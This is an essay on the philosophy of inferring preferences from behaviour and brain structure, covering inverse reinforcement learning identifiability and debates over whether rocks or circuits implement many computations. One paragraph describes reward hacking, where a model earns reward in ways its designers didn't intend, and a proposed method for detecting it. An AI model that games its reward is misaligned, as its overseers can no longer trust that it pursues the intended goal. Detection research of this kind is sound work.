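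Suppose we can read her program. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. We can tell that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob only because the programmer gave the variables names such as "P_win" and we trust that the names are accurate, but neurons don't have names.

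In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge also includes its algorithm, and structured white-box knowledge adds which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, which are preferences and which select actions. A perfect brain scan would give us white-box knowledge, but we would still have to label the parts, and we could do that in many ways. We could swap "beliefs" and "preferences", or reduce both to mere channels and label nearly the whole brain "action selector", which gives us the indifferent planner again.

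Suppose a chess program tries hard to keep its bishops, and we find a line of code that values a bishop at five pawns. In the discussion of *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong asks whether such a program wants to keep its bishops, or wants to win and overvalues them because of bad programming. The line of code is the same in either case. We would probably say that the program wants to win, because we know why people write chess programs. We can't appeal to a designer's purpose in the same way for the student's brain, because nobody designed it, and evolution did not shape it to help her pass exams.

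Some systems may have no preferences to label. The same post describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then keep pressing another until the outsider presses the switch again. We could say that it likes the first button and the switch overrides its will, that it likes the second and the switch frees it, or that the switch changes what it likes. One commenter thought none of these applied, just as a retractable pen has no views about its button. Armstrong replied that many human values, at least those that people haven't examined much, are like this because considerations of doubtful relevance can switch them back and forth.

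A more hopeful reply is that a brain's structure limits which labels make sense. A commenter on *Learning human preferences* points out that dividing a system into modules often makes it easier to describe. When hockey teams switch ends after the first period, we only need to change which goal each team is attacking in our description, because their skills and tactics stay the same. An AI that looked for short descriptions might therefore discover preferences without anyone telling it to.

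The hockey example is good evidence that the concept of a preference is useful for prediction. It works well partly because the teams have one clear goal, which reverses while everything else stays fixed. The student's habits, cravings and plans don't separate as neatly. Armstrong accepts that this is worth investigating empirically, but notes that the division that gives the shortest description may not be the one that separates her preferences from her errors. Another commenter suggests that preferences might be something observers calculate from the algorithm rather than a part of it.

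### Assumptions about error

People do judge each other's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions* defines them as assumptions that can distinguish between pairs that generate the same policy. One example is the assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. If the student later learns what the label said and wishes she had taken the pill, this assumption favours the first row of the table. Without it, her words also fit a fully rational planner paired with a reward for expressing regret.

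An experiment may not reveal which preference a person has. In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) considers somebody who bids for chocolate just after an announcer mentions a random number. A high number raises the bid and a low one reduces it. The bidder may be prone to anchoring, or may enjoy naming prices close to numbers heard recently. Similarly, a person who seems to prefer milk chocolate may really prefer dark but be swayed by the announcer's use of the word "sweet". Armstrong lists six combinations of bias and preference that all produce the same bids.

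Suppose the bidder can choose the number that the announcer mentions. A bidder who enjoys matching numbers should choose a low one, to get that enjoyment at a low price. A bidder who knows about anchoring might choose the price they would have bid anyway, to cancel the bias. Most of us would accept the result of this experiment, but Armstrong points out that we do so because we already assume that people want to keep their money and don't have elaborate preferences about numbers. A theorist who rejects these assumptions can always add another reward to explain the bidder's choice.

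Scientists in other fields also rely on assumptions that the data don't prove, but a physicist who assumes the wrong law may discover the mistake through a new experiment. Two pairs that generate the same full policy predict the same result in every experiment, so a mistaken assumption about the student's preferences could go undetected however much data we collect about her behaviour.

We might not have to write the assumptions out by hand. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that an AI that already understood human concepts could get most of them if we told it to treat a collection of psychology research as roughly true. Armstrong told a commenter that this wouldn't give the right assumptions, but that it would come closer than other approaches and might be refined. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with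 Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he locates preferences in people's mental models of the world, in which they label outcomes as good or bad. That makes the brain's internal structure relevant, but Armstrong had to choose to count those labels as preferences.

Another approach is to learn the planner from data. One early attempt, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a planner that is rational apart from random errors, then adjusts it to fit somebody who makes systematic ones. The method assumes that people are close to rational, or that we can train the planner on tasks where we already know what they want. For instance, we could pay the student for correct answers in a quiz and study her mistakes. But we would be assuming that she wants the money, and that she reads medicine labels about as carefully as quiz questions. These assumptions are reasonable, and much weaker than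 assuming a full list of her biases, so the approach may be useful in practice even though the theorem still applies to it.

Watching how her behaviour changes with experience might also help. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* imagines a toddler choosing repeatedly between a cupcake and a cricket. At first the toddler sometimes eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth trial reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If learning moves people towards what they want, the toddler wants the cupcake. That assumption is plausible here, but it fails for addicts if they learn to crave a drug more without enjoying it more.

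### What a known planner would reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Researchers in this field usually assume a particular planner, and recent theorems show how much they could learn about somebody's rewards if the assumption were correct. The most common choice is noisy rationality, in which better actions are more likely but not certain:

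probability of a in situation s ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / τ)

Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. The noise level τ determines how often the person makes mistakes. If the student leaves the pill 80% of the time, leaving it must be better by τ × log(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39τ. That is 1.39 points if τ is 1 and 13.9 points if τ is 10. The researcher can't tell from her choices whether she has a weak preference and chooses carefully or a strong one and chooses carelessly, and so has to choose a value for τ.

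Even with τ fixed at 1, many reward functions fit. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them. Written for a policy that doesn't change over time, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next situation)

where v can be any function that assigns a number to each situation. If v is 0 everywhere, the reward for an action is just the logarithm of how often the person takes it, which is close to the trivial construction. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the corresponding theorem: if we know γ and how actions lead to new situations, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a quantity that depends on the situation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to more general, including continuous, situations and actions. It adds that rewards can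 also differ freely for events that have no chance of happening.

For example, suppose now that the pill really does make the student drowsy and that there is no discounting. One reward function takes away 3 points when she swallows the pill. Another takes away the 3 points during the drowsy hour that follows instead. Her total is the same either way, so she makes the same choices. A doctor who could offer a pill without drowsiness would need to know which function is right, because the student would dislike the new pill just as much under the first function but welcome it under the second.

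The policy can't reveal this because it depends only on differences between the actions available in each situation, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains. Researchers can add a normalisation, a rule that selects one reward function from all those that fit, but this doesn't show that the selected function is the person's own. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's original method from 2000 also selected a single function. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the method required the observed behaviour to beat every alternative by a margin.

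The same limit applies to AI systems. *IR$^3$* (2026) proposes a way to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, by recovering the reward function that the model learned in training. The method compares the trained model with a reference model and identifies the reward for each response up to a constant that depends on the prompt. We can therefore learn how much better one response is than another only if both answer the same prompt.

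More varied observations can reduce this kind of ambiguity. If we saw the student choose among several pills, some of which didn't cause drowsiness, we could find out whether she dislikes swallowing pills or being drowsy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2022 proof that a learned reward function will work in new environments, even if we can't identify it fully, as long as the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes. But *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) reports that in a two-player game, observing a single fixed pair of policies isn't always enough to find even a reward function that would lead one player to respond to the other in roughly the same way as the true one.

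Extra variety helps only if the assumed planner is correct. Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so they should average out over many observations. But if the student misreads every label as a warning about drowsiness, she will keep refusing harmless pills before her exams. An AI that assumed noisy rationality would become increasingly confident that she doesn't much mind the pain.

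## Whether a rock implements every program

Looking inside the student's brain can help separate her wants from her mistakes only if there is a fact about which program her brain runs. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that any ordinary object, such as a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. The philosopher John Searle made a similar claim about programs in general. If Searle was right, the student's brain and the stove each run both a program for somebody who wants relief but misreads labels and a program for somebody who wants to be in pain.

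### The simple mapping account

Both arguments rely on a lenient view of what it takes to run a program, called the simple mapping account. On this view, a physical system performs a computation if we can pair its physical states, or groups of them, with the computation's states so that the two go through matching transitions. Putnam held this view in the 1960s.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun. Suppose its temperature goes from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13. If we pair 10 and 12 with "0", and 11 and 13 with "1", the rock has produced 0101, like a device that keeps reversing its last output.

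The account is attractive because it applies equally to neurons, silicon and brass cogs, and because, as Sprevak (2012) points out in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, it makes no reference to anybody's opinions or interests. Whether a suitable mapping exists is a matter of fact, but suitable mappings are very easy to find.

### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's own example is an automaton that has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA. He shows that a rock does the same between 12:00 and 12:07:

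1. Consider the rock's total physical state, which includes the exact condition of every particle. Putnam argues that this state never repeats, because the rock is always exposed to radiation and gravity from things that keep changing.
2. Group together all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, and call the group s₁. Do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇. The groups don't overlap, because no total state repeats.
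3. Let a be the state of being in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and let b be the state of being in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
4. Pair a with A and b with B. The rock goes through abababa, so it goes through ABABABA.

The same method works for any automaton without inputs. We list the states it would go through, then assign each minute's group to the next state on the list.

Many legitimate physical states are, like a and b, collections of very different arrangements, so a and b can't be dismissed as artificial on that ground alone. A computer, for instance, can store a 1 as different electrical signals in different components. Peter Godfrey-Smith, who named the simple mapping account, suggests that the states we group together must be physically similar. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural groupings that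 would solve the problem, and he looks for a different mistake in the argument.

Searle's version is less formal. He claims that a wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must have the same structure as WordStar, an early word processor. He concludes that a system performs a computation only relative to an observer who interprets it as doing so. Putnam's argument is the better one to test because Searle doesn't construct the mapping between the molecules' movements and the program.

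Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, sets out why such results seem to threaten computational theories of mind. The following claims can't all be true:

- A bucket of water has no mind.
- Running the right program is enough to have a mind.
- A system runs a program if there is a mapping between them.
- There is a mapping between the bucket and the right program.

The conflict would be the same if we replaced "has a mind" with "is in pain". Most critics reject the claim that a mapping is enough for a system to run a program, but Schweizer rejects the claim that running the right program is enough for it to have a mind. He says that no other science has a rule like this, and that a bucket shows no abilities, such as language or planning, for a program to explain. A program could still help to explain what a brain does even if a bucket ran it too.

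That may answer the bucket objection to cognitive science, but it doesn't settle what the student wants. If a mapping is enough to implement a program, her brain runs countless programs, and we would need some other way to decide which of them explains her choice.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers argues that Putnam's rock doesn't run the automaton, because a real implementation has to satisfy what he calls strong conditionals. If the system were in state a, however it got there, it would have to go into state b. It isn't enough that b happened to follow a between 12:00 and 12:07. The rock in the sun fails this test because at 10 degrees it warms to 11 in the morning, but in the evening it would cool to 9, which isn't paired with any state.

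Putnam tried to show that each of the rock's states causes the next. He imagined a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows the rock's state at one moment and everything that acts on the rock from then on, and so could work out what the rock does next. Chalmers objects that this being is using information about what acts on the rock during the next minute. The rock's state at 12:03 doesn't determine its state at 12:04 by itself, since a slight change in its surroundings could put it in a different state.

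The rock also fails to reproduce the transitions that the automaton never made. Suppose the automaton's rules also take it from C to D and from D to E. The automaton never enters C during the seven minutes, so Putnam's method pairs nothing with C, and nothing about the rock makes it true that C would lead to D. The rock matches only a trace, the sequence of states on a single run. A turnstile that nobody uses all day still has its unused transition, because a coin would have unlocked it.

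Putnam had replied to a related objection about what would have happened if the rock had *not* been in state a. He said that such questions depend on vague comparisons between possible worlds. Chalmers's requirement avoids this problem by covering all, or nearly all, situations in which the system is in state a, so nobody has to judge which is most similar to the actual one.

This requirement suits preferences well, because the student's preferences include what she would choose if the pill didn't make her drowsy or if the exam were cancelled. A film of her morning would show the same sequence of events, but it wouldn't determine what she would have done with a different pill.

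### A clock and a dial

Chalmers treated strong conditionals as enough to defeat the triviality argument in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993). He later found that a rock needs only two simple additions to satisfy them. One is a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and the other is a dial, a part that stays in whatever position somebody puts it.

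Suppose an automaton's rules are A → B, B → A, C → D and D → A. We can pair its states with combinations of clock and dial as follows.

| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D | A | B |

On the actual run, the dial is at 1 and the system alternates between A and B. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the system would have started in C and gone on to D. Every rule now holds reliably, including those for states the system never enters. For a larger automaton, we add dial positions until every state appears under at least one of them. The clock must not run out of states, so Chalmers assumes it has infinitely many, which he thinks is fairly realistic for continuous physical systems.

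A mark on a rock could serve as a dial, and radioactive decay might serve as a clock. If it didn't, we could attach a wristwatch to the rock. So Putnam's conclusion holds almost unchanged for automata without inputs.

Chalmers attributes the result that a rock implements every program to the use of automata without inputs. Each state of such an automaton has only one possible successor, so the automaton follows a fixed path that eventually loops. A clock can implement it because a clock has nearly the same structure. This structure describes a mind poorly, because what a person does next depends on what happens to her.

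### Adding inputs and outputs

Requiring a system to have the right inputs and outputs rules out most rocks, because a rock can't hear the offer of a painkiller and turn it down. Putnam accepted this and made the weaker claim that any system with a given pattern of inputs and outputs implements *every* automaton with that pattern.

Chalmers illustrates how much this would still include with two automata. One outputs 0 whatever number it receives. The other checks whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. They behave identically, but the second does far more computation. On Putnam's claim, any device that implements the first also implements the second. Functionalism would then amount to judging minds by their behaviour alone, because any device with the right behaviour would also have the right internal organisation.

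His construction again covers only the actual run. If the device had received another number, its internal states might not have changed in the way the prime tester's rules require. Chalmers finds that adding a dial and an input memory fixes this too. The input memory is a part that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. We pair each record of inputs with the state the prime tester would have reached after receiving them. A device that always outputs 0 then implements the prime tester, as long as it has a dial and records its inputs.

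This result is worse for the proposal than the rock is, because we hoped that looking inside the brain would help us choose between planner–reward pairs that produce the same behaviour. We could write each pair as an automaton with the same inputs and outputs. If the student carried a dial and a video camera that recorded everything she saw and heard, she would implement all of these automata, and we would learn nothing from looking inside that we hadn't already learned from her behaviour.

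### Automata with separate parts

To avoid this, Chalmers replaces the finite-state automaton with a combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components. Each component's next value can depend on the inputs and the current values of all the components. To implement the automaton, a physical system needs a separate part for each component, and Chalmers requires each part to occupy its own region of space.

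For example, suppose an automaton has two components, X and Y, and at each step each takes the other's previous value. Starting from X = 0 and Y = 1, they swap to 1 and 0, then back again. We can let the left half of a rock stand for X and the right half for Y. If the left half goes through physical states l₁, l₂ and l₃ while the right half goes through r₁, r₂ and r₃, we pair the left states with 0, 1 and 0 and the right states with 1, 0 and 1. The rock then matches the automaton on this run.

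But the rules must also hold for combinations that didn't occur. If the left half were in l₁ while the right half was in r₂, both components would be 0, so both should stay at 0. But if the left half changes like a clock, it will go to l₂ whatever the right half does, and we have paired l₂ with 1. To implement the automaton, the left half would have to respond to the right half, and an ordinary rock has no suitable mechanism for that.

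The number of such requirements grows very quickly with the number of components. Chalmers considers an automaton with 1,000 components that can each take 10 values, which is modest compared with a brain. Even without inputs, it has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, and each must lead to the correct one of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible next states. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states would meet all these requirements at less than one in (10¹⁰⁰⁰) raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

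That figure is less decisive than it looks, because a sceptic can choose a mapping to fit what the rock did, as Putnam did. Chalmers's other argument handles this better. For such a mapping to work, every component would have to keep a record of every other component, so that no combination ever led to an ambiguous state. With three components, each record would become at least three times as long at every step, and after 100 steps it would be at least 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length. A system that imitated a brain in this way would outgrow the known universe in a fraction of a second.

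Chalmers admits that such a system is still logically possible and that his definition wrongly counts it as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition, but doesn't work out the details. This gap hardly matters to somebody studying an actual brain.

He accepts that any complex system, including a brain, also implements many simpler automata, and that our choice of description may depend on our purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a similar position to Matthias Scheutz, who also requires mappings to respect causal relations. On Scheutz's view, everything performs a few computations, some of which encode the others in a fairly unproblematic way. This is a much weaker claim than that everything computes everything, but anyone who wants *the* utility function of a brain still has to choose between the computations that remain.

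### What counts as a separate part

Sprevak presents three challenges to this account, and the most serious one is about the requirement of separate parts. Without that requirement, the combinatorial-state automaton doesn't block the argument that a rock implements every program, because we can turn any list of values into a single number. For example, we can write the list [2, 1] as 2² × 3¹ = 12 and the list [1, 2] as 2¹ × 3² = 18. An automaton that goes from the first list to the second is then an ordinary finite-state automaton that goes from 12 to 18.

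So it matters a great deal what makes two parts separate, and Sprevak argues that occupying separate regions of space is the wrong test. It excludes some real computers, since signals at different radio frequencies can carry different values through the same space. Chalmers himself notes that computers move data around in memory, so a component needn't stay in one place.

Sprevak also thinks the test is too permissive. He divides an ordinary object into neighbouring regions, uses Putnam's method to find an automaton in each, and treats whatever happens at the borders as inputs and outputs. The whole object then seems to implement a combinatorial-state automaton. This works for a single run. He says it isn't hard to make the transitions hold in other circumstances, but he doesn't show how, and the two halves of the rock failed at this step. If Chalmers is right about the growing records, this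 can't be done for a rock. The objection therefore seems weaker than the one about radio signals, though it shows that dividing a system into regions achieves little unless the regions respond to each other in the right way.

The account also leaves out distinctions that matter to how a program works. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has a head that follows instructions and a tape that holds data. When we describe the machine as a combinatorial-state automaton, both become entries in the same long list. We could label the entries, but Sprevak points out that other designs would need different labels, including the models that cognitive scientists use for vision and movement. We hoped to find the student's wants stored separately from the machinery that acts on them, but a description that doesn't distinguish data from instructions is unlikely to show that separation.

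The remaining challenge is that nobody has explained what a mapping is, and if mappings depend on minds, so does computation. The challenge is fair, but it applies equally to measurement and other uses of mathematics in science, so it gives little reason to doubt computation in particular.

Sprevak himself suggests that which computation a system performs depends partly on what its parts represent. That would put the proposal's steps in the wrong order, because we couldn't identify the computation from a physical description alone. We would first need to know what the symbols in the student's head refer to. Chalmers rejects accounts of this kind because he thinks representation is too poorly understood to serve as a foundation.

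Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini offer a test that doesn't mention representation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, we should learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from the physical state as from the computational state. The rock in the sun fails because we can tell from a temperature of 12 degrees that this is the second 0, but we can't tell that from "0" alone. Putnam's groups fail for the same reason, since we can tell from s₃ that the rock is on its third step.

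### Whether unused possibilities matter to experience

Each of these replies to Putnam relies partly on what a system would do in circumstances that never arise. Bishop argues in *Dancing with Pixies* that such possibilities can't affect what a system experiences.

He starts from a machine that Alan Turing described, a wheel that clicks between three positions unless a lever stops it. If we know that the lever will stay off, we know the wheel will go 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and we can use Putnam's method to find that sequence in any object. A robot's program is far more complicated, but for a known series of inputs it also goes through a single sequence of states, so reproducing that sequence doesn't require a system larger than the universe.

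Bishop imagines a robot that has experiences because of the program it runs, and that is looking at something red. One by one, he deletes the branches of the program that the robot won't take on this occasion, until only a single sequence of steps is left. If the robot's experience of red depended on the deleted branches, it would fade or suddenly disappear along the way, even though none of the deleted instructions would have run. Bishop thinks this would require a non-physical influence. So the simplified robot must have the same experience, and since any object goes through a matching sequence, every object must have it too. He takes this as a reason to deny that running a program is enough for experience.

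Bishop reports Chalmers's objection that the simplified robot is insensitive to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies with the example of a robot whose camera is damaged, so that its stored image is always red. This robot is also insensitive to the colours around it, but its program receives the same data as before, so presumably its experience doesn't change.

This reply isn't convincing, because the damaged robot's program would still respond differently if the stored image changed, while the simplified robot has lost that ability. Chalmers similarly argues that the brain of a person who is blind, deaf and paralysed would still respond if something stimulated it, even if nothing does.

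The argument from deleted branches is harder to answer. One could reply that deleting the branches is a physical change, because it alters what the robot is disposed to do, and that experience might depend on dispositions. But then how much the student's burn hurt could depend on connections in her brain that played no part in that morning's events. Some people will accept this, and others will take it as a reason to doubt that pain is a computation.

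The argument poses less of a problem for preferences. If we removed everything in the student's brain that she didn't use that morning, she would still leave the pill on the table, but nothing about her would determine what she'd do if the pill were harmless. It would then be odd to say that she preferred passing to relief. So strong conditionals may belong in a definition of what she wants, even if they don't belong in a definition of how much her hand hurts.

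### Whether the mapping does the computing

Another reply comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work it takes to solve a problem. Suppose we want to use a rock to find out whether 91 is prime. Before we can pair the rock's states with the steps of the calculation, we have to do the calculation ourselves and find that 91 is 7 × 13, so the rock contributes nothing. With a calculator, we can read the display in the same simple way for every calculation, without knowing the answer in advance.

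Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, makes this argument with the whole numbers. We can pair the first step of any program with 1, the second with 2, and so on, but nobody thinks the numbers are running the program. Manheim says the same of a chess-playing waterfall that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses, where the mapping does all the computing. A genuine implementation needs only a mapping that is simple compared with the computation.

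The philosopher Jack Copeland makes a related objection, that Putnam chooses the mapping after the fact, when he should settle it before seeing what the system does. Bishop answers a similar complaint by pointing out that we could run the robot again with the same inputs, using a mapping chosen in advance. But we would have that mapping only because somebody had already run the program once.

The complexity reply shows that rocks are useless as computers. It also gives a principled reason to prefer some mappings to others, which the simple mapping account doesn't. It is less clear that the reply explains what a rock is doing. A commenter on the post objects that nobody had to write out a mapping for a brain before it could be conscious. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, and a mapping from the popcorn to that computation exists, it shouldn't matter whether anyone has worked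 out the mapping.

One supporter of the proposal compared a person's utility function to a digit of pi that nobody has calculated, which is definite even though it is unknown. Putnam's mapping is just as definite, so supporters can't dismiss the objection merely because nobody has found the mapping. They need to argue that complicated mappings don't count.

Another commenter suggests measuring this with two records, one of everything that happens in a brain during one second and one of everything that happens in a sandstorm. The test compares the shortest program that produces the brain's record from scratch with the shortest one that produces it with access to the sandstorm's record. If the programs take 1,000,000 and 990,000 bits, the sandstorm's record hardly helps. If the second takes only 1,000 bits, the sandstorm may in some sense be doing what the brain does. The commenter notes that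 somebody has to choose a format for the records, and that it is hard to specify a suitable one without appealing to what people find easy to read.

Manheim conceded in the discussion that "refuting" might be too strong a word, since the post doesn't give a general account of which systems compute what. Limiting the complexity of the mapping excludes the rock, because the rock's mapping contains the whole calculation. A similar limit matters in research on neural networks, where sufficiently powerful mappings can make almost any network match almost any algorithm. But limiting complexity doesn't help us choose between two equally simple mappings, as when the same electrical gate computes AND under one labelling of its voltages and OR under another.

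## Which of several computations a system performs

Even if Putnam was wrong that a rock implements every automaton, a computer or a brain might perform several computations at once, with no physical fact to single one out. This problem, called the indeterminacy of computation, is harder to dismiss than Putnam's argument. His mapping from physical states to computational states covered a single run and contained the whole calculation. The mappings behind the indeterminacy problem can be written in one line, stay the same from run to run, and fit what the system would do with any input.

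Programmers say that two makes of laptop run the same sorting program, or that two programs sort the same list by different methods. But Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about what makes two physical processes run the same method. If the student's brain runs two programs equally well, and the programs amount to different wants, we can't tell what she wants even from a perfect brain scan.

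### One gate, two truth tables

A logic gate is a small circuit whose output depends on its inputs. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes one that outputs 5 volts when both inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. Before we can treat it as doing logic, someone has to decide which voltage stands for "true" (T) and which for "false" (F).

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V is true | If 0 V is true |
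|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | T, T → T | F, F → F |

If 5 volts counts as true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts counts as true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR.

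The same swap works for any circuit whose gates have two voltage levels. Every AND gate becomes an OR gate and vice versa, while NOT gates, which reverse their input, stay the same. Bishop and Nasuto say that the number of consistent readings falls as a circuit gets more complex. That seems right, but this swap is available however complex the circuit is.

Reading a gate as AND or as OR may make very little difference. Suppose a sensor on each of a car's two doors sends the gate 5 volts when the door is shut and 0 volts when it is open. The gate outputs 5 volts when both doors are shut and 0 volts when at least one is open. One engineer might call it an AND for shut doors and another might call it an OR for open doors, but they agree about the doors, the voltages and when the warning light will come on.

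### Greatest value or least cost

If true is 1 and false is 0, AND outputs the smaller of its two inputs and OR outputs the larger. So the gate computes the minimum under one labelling and the maximum under the other.

The same ambiguity arises in a circuit that compares two value signals. Suppose the student's brain had one channel for each option, carrying between 0 and 10 volts, and she always chose the option whose channel had the higher voltage. This hypothetical circuit is far simpler than anything in a brain.

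| Reading | Leave the pill | Take the pill | What the circuit selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 7.2 | 6.0 | The higher voltage |
| Value = voltage | 7.2 | 6.0 | The greatest value |
| Cost = 10 − voltage | 2.8 | 4.0 | The least cost |
| Cost = voltage | 7.2 | 6.0 | The greatest cost |

Under every reading, she leaves the pill. If we added 2 volts to the pill's channel, it would reach 8.0 and she would take the pill. This is also true under every reading, since the pill's value would be 8.0 against 7.2, and its cost on the third row would be 2.0 against 2.8. The same holds for any change we make to the voltages, because each reading only renames them. The choice of labels therefore changes how we describe the circuit but not what we predict.

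For many purposes the description doesn't matter either. A utility function has no fixed zero, so seeking the greatest value and seeking the least cost can express the same preference, and an AI that helped her would do the same thing under both readings. The choice of reading does matter to somebody who wants to know how good or bad her morning was, because one treats both options as gains and the other treats both as losses.

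The last row is more worrying, because an AI that accepted it would try to give her more of whatever she avoids. This row is the circuit version of the sign-reversed planner–reward pair. We reject it because we assume that people generally pursue what they want, but we can't infer that from the voltages.

### Two computations in one circuit

Agreeing that a higher voltage always counts as 1 doesn't settle which computation a system performs, as the philosopher Oron Shagrir shows in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. He describes a gate that responds to three ranges of voltage. Its output is above 5 volts if both inputs are, below 2.5 volts if both inputs are, and between 2.5 and 5 volts otherwise. With typical voltages of 1, 4 and 7 for the three ranges, the gate behaves as follows.

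| Inputs | Output | If only voltages above 5 count as 1 | If all voltages above 2.5 count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 V, 1 V | 1 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1 V, 4 V | 4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 1 V, 7 V | 4 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 4 V, 4 V | 4 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 4 V, 7 V | 4 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 7 V, 7 V | 7 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes AND with the higher threshold and OR with the lower one. Shagrir describes another three-range gate that computes AND with either threshold, but can be in two different states at once. When both inputs and the output are at 3 volts, it is turning two 0s into a 0 under the higher threshold and two 1s into a 1 under the lower one.

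Four copies of the AND/OR gate in a row perform four ANDs on one reading and four ORs on the other. If we alternate the two kinds of gate, the row performs four ANDs with the higher threshold, and AND, OR, AND, OR with the lower one. The labelling stays the same from gate to gate. The circuit also meets the conditions that Chalmers used against Putnam, since each gate is a separate part and responds reliably to every input. Shagrir concludes that somebody could build a system that performs two very complex computations at once, with the same number of gates and the same amount of memory.

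Building such a system may be harder than Shagrir suggests. He also describes a gate that is supposed to compute XOR (true when exactly one input is true) under the higher threshold and NAND (false only when both inputs are true) under the lower one. No gate can do both, as inputs of 3 and 7 volts show. Under the higher threshold, these inputs count as 0 and 1, so XOR requires an output above 5 volts. Under the lower threshold, they count as 1 and 1, so NAND requires an output below 2.5 volts.

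Four ranges would solve this problem. For one computation, we could count the lowest two ranges as 0 and the highest two as 1. For the other, we could count the first and third as 0 and the second and fourth as 1. Each wire would then carry a separate digit for each computation, and we could design a gate to perform any operation on both digits. Shagrir's general conclusion therefore still holds, although the circuit now looks like two computers that share their wiring.

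If running the right program is enough to have a mind, a system like this could have two minds. Shagrir suggests one might experience a red ball and the other a blue one. He reports that Chalmers isn't much troubled by this, because a powerful computer running two AI programs might also have two minds. Shagrir thinks the result makes the computational view less plausible, partly because the extra minds would be deluded about the world and have no effect on it.

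Shagrir's argument shows that a system can have the right causal structure for each of two different complex computations. He claims only that such systems are physically possible, and allows that most physical systems may perform just one computation of a given complexity. So his argument doesn't show that the student's brain performs two computations that differ in what she wants.

### What physics leaves open

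Hemmo and Shenker (2022) argue in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* that the problem of identifying which computation a system performs follows from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates the behaviour of particles to properties such as temperature. A microstate is a system's exact condition at a moment. Physicists group microstates that share a property, such as temperature, and there are infinitely many ways to group them. A thermometer and a voltmeter attached to the same device group its microstates differently, and on this view neither grouping is more real than the other.

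Hemmo and Shenker say that a computation requires both a physical process and an assignment of values, such as 0 and 1, to groups of states. Suppose a device passes through eight states. If we assign 1 and 0 alternately, it produces 10101010. If we assign 1 to the first four states and 0 to the rest, it produces 11110000. The laws of physics determine which states the device passes through, but not which assignment to use.

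One could object that some groupings are special because they obey simple laws, as temperature and pressure do in a gas. Hemmo and Shenker reply that other groupings may be just as regular without our noticing, because our senses and instruments don't respond to them.

The "multiple-computations theorem" is the modest claim that systems complex enough to compute perform more than one computation. The argument for it from physics assumes the simple mapping account, under which rocks can also compute. Under stricter accounts, the case for it relies on examples such as Shagrir's. A brain's physical states can be grouped in endless ways, but it doesn't follow that many of those groupings satisfy Chalmers's conditions.

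Hemmo and Shenker argue that choosing between the computations by looking at what the system is connected to leads to an infinite regress. If Shagrir's gate is connected to a printer that responds only to voltages above 5, the gate seems to compute AND. But the printer is another physical system whose states we can group in many ways, so we would need something else to choose between those groupings.

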